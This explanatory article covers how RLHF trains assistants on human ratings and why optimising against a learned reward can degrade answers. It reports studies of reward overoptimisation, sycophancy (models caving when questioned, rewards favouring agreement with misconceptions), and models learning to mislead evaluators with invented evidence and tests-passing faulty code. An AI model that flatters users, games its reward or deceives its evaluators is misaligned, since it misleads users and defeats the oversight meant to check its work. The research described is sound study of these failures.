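# Reward maximisation in AI assistants trained on human ratings, and the choice of what to reward

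## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that score well on a signal learned from human ratings. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The assistant then trains on the second model's prediction for each answer, a single number called the reward.

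The method suits tasks where people recognise good work more easily than they can define it. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply to a worried student, but most people can read two replies and say which they prefer. But the assistant is then trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the helpfulness its developers want, and many disputes about RLHF concern how far the proxy diverges from that helpfulness as training continues.

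### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, supplies much of what the model knows but does not train it to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that also went through the later training stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

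Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of example answers so that it learns to predict text that reads like a good reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT later followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts.

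Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate examples does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym both count as departures from the example. Imitation also teaches the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good ones. To train a model to do better than its examples, developers need to know which answers are better, so they ask raters.

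### Turning comparisons into scores

A rater is a person who compares or grades answers. In one of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, a twenty-year-old asks for tips because he is nervous about his first date tomorrow, a cycle ride to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. Summary A, which a model wrote, covers the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. Summary B, which the young man wrote himself, mentions three years in a relationship, the beach and being terrified, and asks what to bring. A rater might read the post and both summaries and pick one. The training needs only that choice, not a mark out of ten for each summary.

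Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per session by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the training data contains a fair amount of disagreement.

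Developers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one change: the last layer, which would normally choose the next word, gives way to a layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this model until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

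P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. During training, the reward model receives a larger penalty when it gave the rater's choice a lower probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is about 0.31 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.73) if the rater picks A and about 1.31 if the rater picks B, which also changes the two scores more. The reward model's training consists of tens of thousands of these small corrections.

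Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 predict exactly what 2 and 1 predict, and zero has no meaning until somebody assigns it one. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that one can add any amount to the scores of all the answers to a single prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best model that the usual training objective can reach. So a score cannot establish that the answer to one question is better than the answer to another. For example, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, in *Rufus-Air*, ran a single reward model over three public collections of comparisons. The answers that people had preferred averaged −4.23 in one collection, while the answers that people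 had rejected averaged 12.08 in another.

Bradley–Terry scores also have no upper limit. If raters always prefer answer A to answer B, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores widens. A gap of 5 predicts that raters will choose A 99.3% of the time, and larger gaps approach 100% without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes however obvious the choice. The predicted preference then cannot exceed 95%, and widening an already large gap barely improves the fit, but the score of a new answer still has no ceiling. Chang and colleagues call such scores "unbounded and noisy" and warn that the better response does not always get the higher score. Unlike an exam marked out of 100, a Bradley–Terry score has neither a full mark nor a mark that can be set as good enough.

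### Training against the score

The last stage needs no raters, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

One common family of algorithms compares each answer with others that the same model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose the assistant writes four answers that score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 1. The algorithm raises the probability of the answer that scored 2, lowers the probability of the two that scored 0.5, and leaves the one that scored 1 roughly alone. If all four had scored 50, it would have made no adjustment. Each answer gets a single score with no reasons, so when an answer scores well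 because of its clear second paragraph, the assistant also becomes more likely to repeat the clumsy first one.

Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning produces far more attempts than people could judge. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. A reward model therefore mostly grades answers that no rater has seen. Developers can send some of the improved assistant's answers back to raters and fit a new reward model, a loop the InstructGPT paper describes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, however, came from earlier models that had only been fine-tuned, without reinforcement learning. Its reward model had therefore learned largely from weaker answers than those it went on to grade.

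For this reason developers normally add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the assistant's behaviour moves away from the starting model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the assistant from giving only one type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be meaningful. The developers choose the penalty's strength, written β.

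Direct preference methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). These methods make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones while still limiting how far the assistant drifts from the starting model.

### From video games to chat assistants

People had been training software on human judgements for years before 2017, but Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, were the first to make it work for complex behaviour in large neural networks. Their systems played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. Between half an hour and five hours of this feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. The method was meant for tasks that lacked a scoring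 rule, such as a backflip, which one simulated robot learned from about an hour of feedback.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020, using 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the lead over the human-written summaries by about five points, though their larger model trained on comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time. The team also took unusual care over the raters, because an earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought fairly poor.

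With InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI widened the task from summaries to whatever its customers typed. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of these raters had also supplied the training comparisons, which could have biased the result, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same training methods, with slight differences in data collection.

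By 2026 learned ratings had become one signal among several. Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the training that follows pretraining. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside two alternatives, automatic tests and rubrics. Automatic tests work mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes how an AI judge scores an answer against it and turns the outcome into a single reward. A reward model, an AI judge, a test and a person all count as graders in training because each can score an answer.

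Amazon's Rufus-Air shows how the mix of training signals has changed. Its training runs through eight stages, mostly with automatic tests and AI judges. The learned preference reward comes last because the team regarded it as the easiest to exploit and wanted to use it for the shortest time. The team hired no raters and used a reward model that others had published, so human judgement influenced the assistant only indirectly. This stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Rufus-Air is one published recipe, and the companies behind the leading assistants do not release theirs in full. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives only an outline, in which several weighted signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour,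 and whether users like them.

### Rating, reward, quality and goal

Discussions of RLHF often mix up four things that one answer can involve. Summary A, the one about the beach, can illustrate the differences.

When a rater picks response A over response B, the rating records one person's choice on one occasion, under the developers' instructions. During training, the reward model may then give A a score of, say, 1.4. This score is the reward, and A would have received it even if nobody had ever rated A. Rewards are only loosely related to ratings. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time.

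The quality the developers want is a separate matter. Stiennon and colleagues defined it as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. By that standard A is flawed, because it leaves out the festival, and with it the young man's reason for thinking that this is not quite a standard first date. A careful rater might hold this against A, but a hurried one might not notice. Ratings also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting ratings for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The same answer could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, with its quality unchanged. The raters also had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

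Last, the reward does not show what goal the model has, if it has one. The training algorithm uses the 1.4 to change the model's parameters, and a procedure that maximises a number need not produce a model that aims to maximise it. Summary A could have been written by a model with no aims, acting out of trained habit, by a model that aims to summarise posts faithfully, or by one that aims to write whatever a grader will score highly. All three would have earned the same 1.4, and the training would have reinforced them equally.

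## Why training on a score has no natural stopping point

The last stage of RLHF has a precise objective. For each prompt, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The average covers every answer the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. The second term is the KL penalty, and β is its strength. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to one answer at a time when they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human comparisons. They subtracted β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one from that answer's reward. An answer that becomes ten times as likely loses 2.3β, and one that becomes a tenth as likely gains 2.3β. The objective has no target level of reward.

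### The best model under the objective

Nobody has to run the training to find out which model would do best on this objective. At the best model, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so every answer must have the same reward after the penalty. Solving that condition gives a formula that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use as the starting point for direct preference methods:

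new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The new probabilities come from multiplying each answer's old probability by its factor, then dividing the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so whether a β of 1 is strong or weak depends on how widely the scores are spread. Ziegler and colleagues kept that spread steady by rescaling their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

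In an invented example, a user shows an assistant a business plan and asks for an opinion. Before training, the assistant gives a plain, useful assessment with probability 0.90, a padded version of it with probability 0.0999, and gushing flattery with probability 0.0001. The reward model scores these answers 1, 2 and 8. Under the formula, the best possible model depends on β as follows.

| β | Plain answer | Padded answer | Flattery | Average reward |
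|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 70.2% | 21.2% | 8.6% | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 98.7% | 7.91 |

Every row is the correct solution for its β, and the average reward rises from each row to the next. A developer who watched only the last column would see steady progress. At β = 0.5, the flattery has become about 9,900 times more likely, which subtracts 4.6 points from its reward of 8 and leaves 3.4. The plain answer has become about 120 times rarer, which adds 2.4 points to its reward of 1, so it also ends up at 3.4, as the formula describes.

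Flattery overtakes the plain answer when β falls to about 0.77. Its rarity gives the user limited protection, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. If the flattery had been a thousand times rarer, at one answer in ten million, it would still have overtaken the plain answer at a β of about 0.44.

### The argument that enough optimisation makes answers worse

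The example is one case of a general argument with three premises: the score has no ceiling, training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and the highest-scoring answers include some that nobody wanted. If all three hold, enough optimisation makes the answers worse.

The lack of a maximum score matters less than the other premises. In the example, flattery took over with a score of 8, and it would have done so even if 8 had been the maximum. A cap helps when it gives good and bad answers the same score. If the reward model could not give more than 2, the flattery and the padded answer would tie. Tied answers keep their original proportions relative to each other, so flattery would never make up more than one answer in a thousand, however small β became, though the plain answer would still disappear.

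In the formula, training moves probability towards high-scoring answers. This is only roughly true of real training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If a model wrote four answers to each of the 31,000 prompts used for InstructGPT, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would turn up about 12 times. Each time, the update would be large, because the answer would score 8 in a group where the others scored 1 or 2. But because such answers appear so rarely, real training may approach the optimum slowly, and a short run may never get close.

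Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. The algorithm had worked as designed, because the update depends only on the reward's value, not on what it stands for. In the flattery example, a reversed sign would have helped, since rewards of −1, −2 and −8 with β at 0.5 give the plain answer a 98.5% share.

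Depending on the reward model, the highest-scoring answers may include unwanted ones, and the evidence suggests that they often do. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the team's larger reward model gave it the higher score only about 63% of the time. In a test on deliberately bad summaries, the larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how superficial features, including verbosity, correlated with which answer was preferred. On average, trained reward models favoured answers with these features (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12).

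Errors like these do not by themselves make answers worse as training goes on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a case where the score equals the true quality plus random noise. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers then always helps, though the average gain in quality is only half the gain in score. Quality falls only if the errors grow for the kinds of answers that optimisation moves towards. In the paper's example, a reward model that learned only from comparisons in which longer answers were better may go on adding points for length after readers have stopped benefiting. OpenAI had already seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

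The argument therefore needs a stronger third premise than the usual one, namely that the reward model is wrong enough about unfamiliar answers to rank bad ones above good ones. This is reasonable to expect, since reinforcement learning produces answers that no rater has compared, but it has to be measured.

### Training is finite and penalised

A training run has a fixed number of steps, and once it reaches the best model for a given β, the objective offers no gain from moving further. With β at 2, the best model in the example produces no more than 0.3% flattery, however long training lasts. RLHF has a stopping point in this sense, and anyone who predicts that a chat assistant will end up producing nothing but flattery has to explain why its developers would choose a β small enough, or a run long enough, to cause that.

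But developers choose β and the number of training steps, and they can't work out the right value for either from the ratings, because raters only compared answers. In the example, a developer who sets β at 1 gets a mostly useful assistant, and one who sets it at 0.5 gets one that flatters. To predict this, developers would need to know the flattery's score and its starting probability, and with real models they know neither in advance.

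The penalty also applies to any change in the assistant's habits, so it penalises becoming more accurate as much as becoming more flattering if both changes are equally large. Setting β doesn't determine how far the assistant will move from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random starting conditions sometimes finished at quite different distances from it. For some experiments, they chose a target distance and let the software raise or lower β by up to 2% at each update until the model reached it. This made the runs consistent, but the researchers still had to choose the target distance.

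### Measuring where the decline begins

Researchers had often seen answers get worse under heavy optimisation, but human ratings cost too much for anyone to chart the decline carefully. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a model. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, and set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The team then optimised an assistant against a proxy and recorded how the assistant's gold score changed, setting the scale so that its average before optimisation was 0.

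They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, so the assistant does not change. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant, as in ordinary RLHF. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting model as the KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the distance is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

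The gold score rose at first and later fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a governs how fast quality improves at the start, and b governs how soon improvement gives way to decline. Each method has its own a and b. The original formulas use α and β, but a and b avoid confusion with the strength of the KL penalty. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. After that, both formulas keep falling without a floor.

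Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it on new experiments with n up to 60,000. It predicted the results well. Their reinforcement learning formula implies an infinitely steep rise near the start, and they say it probably fails there.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With the assistant and the amount of data fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a for reinforcement learning hardly changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial one.

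A six-billion-parameter assistant began with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any faster. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, however, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expect that the curves may break down for systems that can.

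In experiments by Gao and colleagues that varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the assistant had moved from the starting model. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. Penalised runs earned a higher proxy score at the same distance, as theory predicts, but the gold score showed no measurable benefit. Changing β therefore changed where a run settled on the curve of gold score against distance, but not the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues add that the result could be sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm, and they left the penalty at zero in their other runs.

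KL divergence also failed as a common measure of the amount of optimisation, because reinforcement learning moved the assistant much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A safe KL distance found with one method therefore does not carry over to the other. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

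The synthetic judge limits what these results can show. Its verdicts are consistent, whereas human raters often disagree. The proxies had the same architecture as the judge, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. The judge is also a reward model, and as training moves the assistant far from its starting point, the judge too scores answers unlike any it learned from. A falling gold score is therefore an imperfect sign of falling quality. Most importantly, the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its judge but leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people need, which is the subject of the research on sycophancy. Leaving out that second gap probably makes the results look better than they would in real RLHF.

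### The same curve with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern with human raters in 2020. They trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some moved a little from the starting model and others a long way. They then asked people to compare the summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With further optimisation, people's preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until a higher predicted preference went with a lower real one. The test used an early version of the reward model and covered only one kind of task, but it did not depend on an artificial judge.

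Stiennon and colleagues also tried the best-of-n method with n as high as 2,048. Besides their reward models, they tested ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Optimising for ROUGE gave worse summaries than optimising for a reward model, and quality peaked earlier. So heavy optimisation can make summaries worse even when the score is a fixed formula that anyone can inspect, rather than one learned from ratings.

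A comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning agrees with what Gao and colleagues later found. At the same average reward, people judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose developers have M comparisons and allow the model to move K nats from its starting point. The largest improvement they can hope for then grows roughly as

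√(the smaller of ln M and K)

When K, the limit on distance, is small, it limits the improvement. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M, the number of relevant comparisons, the amount of data becomes the limit instead, and moving further risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, more data helps only a little. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

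In the idealised version of their model, improvement levels off but does not turn into decline. The ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer it has learned nothing about gets an average score. Optimising this score cannot make answers worse on average, however far it goes. This supports the narrower version of the argument, that answers get worse only if the reward model gives high scores that the comparisons do not justify, and not merely because the score is imperfect.

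To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Using 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, they looked for the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when they added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. The results therefore show that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The team selected or reweighted existing answers, using the same exponential formula as in the flattery example, and did not train any assistant by reinforcement learning. They list human ratings and real training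 as the next things to test.

### Repeated rounds of rating and retraining

If the trouble comes from answers that no rater has seen, an obvious response is to collect ratings on the new answers and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. Raters preferred the resulting language model's summaries 71% of the time over those of a model trained using only ratings of the original GPT-2's output. For the simpler task of continuing text in a given style, the extra rounds made no difference.

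Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of this procedure. If a run covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, the gold score is b × d × ln k higher than with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The formula still predicts a peak, but k times further from the starting model. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

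Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, dropped those assumptions and ran four rounds. They used an assistant with 410 million parameters, much smaller reward models, and a seven-billion-parameter judge in place of people. The reward models became more reliable from round to round and the gold score rose, but for most versions of the procedure the gains shrank after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far the assistant could improve, while continuing from later versions often failed to undo damage from an early round.

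Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated rounds of RLHF can make matters worse. Each answer earns a reward and also becomes training data for the next reward model, but standard training counts only the reward. The assistant can then settle on poor answers that the current reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on data full of such answers can reinforce the error. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. They show mathematically that if training also counted an answer's effect on the next reward model, it would discount answers that the current one overrates. They add a penalty based on this effect, and in tests with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it produced better answers than standard repeated RLHF.

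The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different procedures. In Gauthier and colleagues' theory, each reward model learns only from the current assistant's answers, whereas the best procedure Wolf and colleagues found also keeps the older comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues also found in small-scale tests that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value. Their proofs assume that each retraining has a single best solution, which neural networks do not guarantee, and the assistants in both sets of experiments are tiny by current standards. The evidence so far favours repeated rounds that keep all the data, but none of it shows that they remove the peak.

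### Direct preference methods have the same peak

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model that could give unreliable scores to unfamiliar answers. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, avoid the problem. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each, and used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

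For all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With a loose limit on distance, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse as training continued. The smallest model declined most. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results well when the win rate replaced the gold score, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. DPO tends to make answers longer, and correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline. GPT-4 was the judge, so these results share some of the weaknesses of a synthetic gold model.

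The three methods' formulas may explain part of this. Each method's penalty depends on the gap between how much likelier the preferred answer has become and how much likelier the rejected one has, multiplied by β. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so widening the gap always reduces the penalty a little more. IPO's penalty is lowest when the gap is exactly 1 and rises if the gap becomes larger, so training pulls the model back when it overshoots. SLiC's penalty reaches zero at a gap of 1 and stays there, so training stops pushing the gap wider but does not pull the model back. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two, with little or none in their largest model, and that SLiC performed much like DPO.

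## Where pleasing the rater and helping the rater come apart

A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. If raters tend to pick the more soothing of two answers, the reward model learns to favour soothing answers, and more ratings of the same kind only strengthen that preference. Experiments with a synthetic judge leave this problem out. Whether high ratings go to the answers that help people depends partly on what a rating measures.

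### Three things a rating could measure

Approval in the moment is a person's judgment of an answer when they read it. Approval on reflection is the judgment they would give later, after checking the facts and seeing how the advice turned out. A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they ever approve of it. A thumbs-up records only approval in the moment. Developers could learn about approval on reflection by asking again a month later, but that is slow and expensive. Rewarding interests directly would require someone to decide what is good for the user.

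The three standards often agree. Suppose a woman whose father has just died of a heart attack asks an assistant whether she should have noticed the signs. A reply that explains how easily families miss them will comfort her that night, and she will probably still be glad of it a year later. A reply that lists everything she overlooked would fail all three standards. But if she adds that she has had chest pains herself since the funeral, a reply that only comforts her could still earn a thumbs-up without telling her that she needs to see a doctor.

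A man who has finished his first novel asks the assistant to tell him it is brilliant. If he is printing ten copies for his family, praise does him no harm. If he is about to leave his job to write full time, the same praise may please him today and anger him after thirty rejections. His request can be worded identically in both cases, so a hired rater who sees only the request cannot tell which situation he is in.

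Approval on reflection can also fail when a user is confident but wrong. A man with flu is sure that antibiotics will cure it and asks how to persuade his doctor to prescribe some. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, so a good answer corrects him, which he may not enjoy. If the assistant helps him get the pills instead, he takes them, recovers in a week as he would have anyway, and credits them, so a month later he still approves of the bad answer.

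*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why immediate approval is a poor guide to whether an answer helped. People like answers that support their existing views, rate before any harm has appeared, and cannot see everything the assistant did. Some users may also rate harmful answers highly on purpose.

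One result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where an assistant goes along with a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. There is some evidence that models represent this distinction internally. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study from October 2026 whose four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, deferential agreement and well-founded agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two.

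### What hired raters miss

A hired rater usually has no personal stake in the answer, so flattery aimed at the user should have less effect. But hired raters still make mistakes, because they often can't tell whether an answer is right.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged a poem, an argument or a maths solution more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned its answers without giving a reason, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long out of date, but the team also examined what the raters had favoured.

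"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic collection on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

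A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the team prepared a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, and well-written false replies looked much like true ones. The replies were not flattering the crowd-workers, who did not hold the false beliefs themselves.

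Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are one cause among several.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem from training to its effect on people. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They were paid more for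 correct judgements, which gave them a reason to look for errors.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The "specific" one learned from ratings of such arguments, and the "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked code. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

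| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence, including statistics, more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

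Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models had only seven billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time to check answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Experts with unlimited time would have caught more errors, but collecting their ratings at scale costs more than most training projects can afford.

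### The pull of long answers

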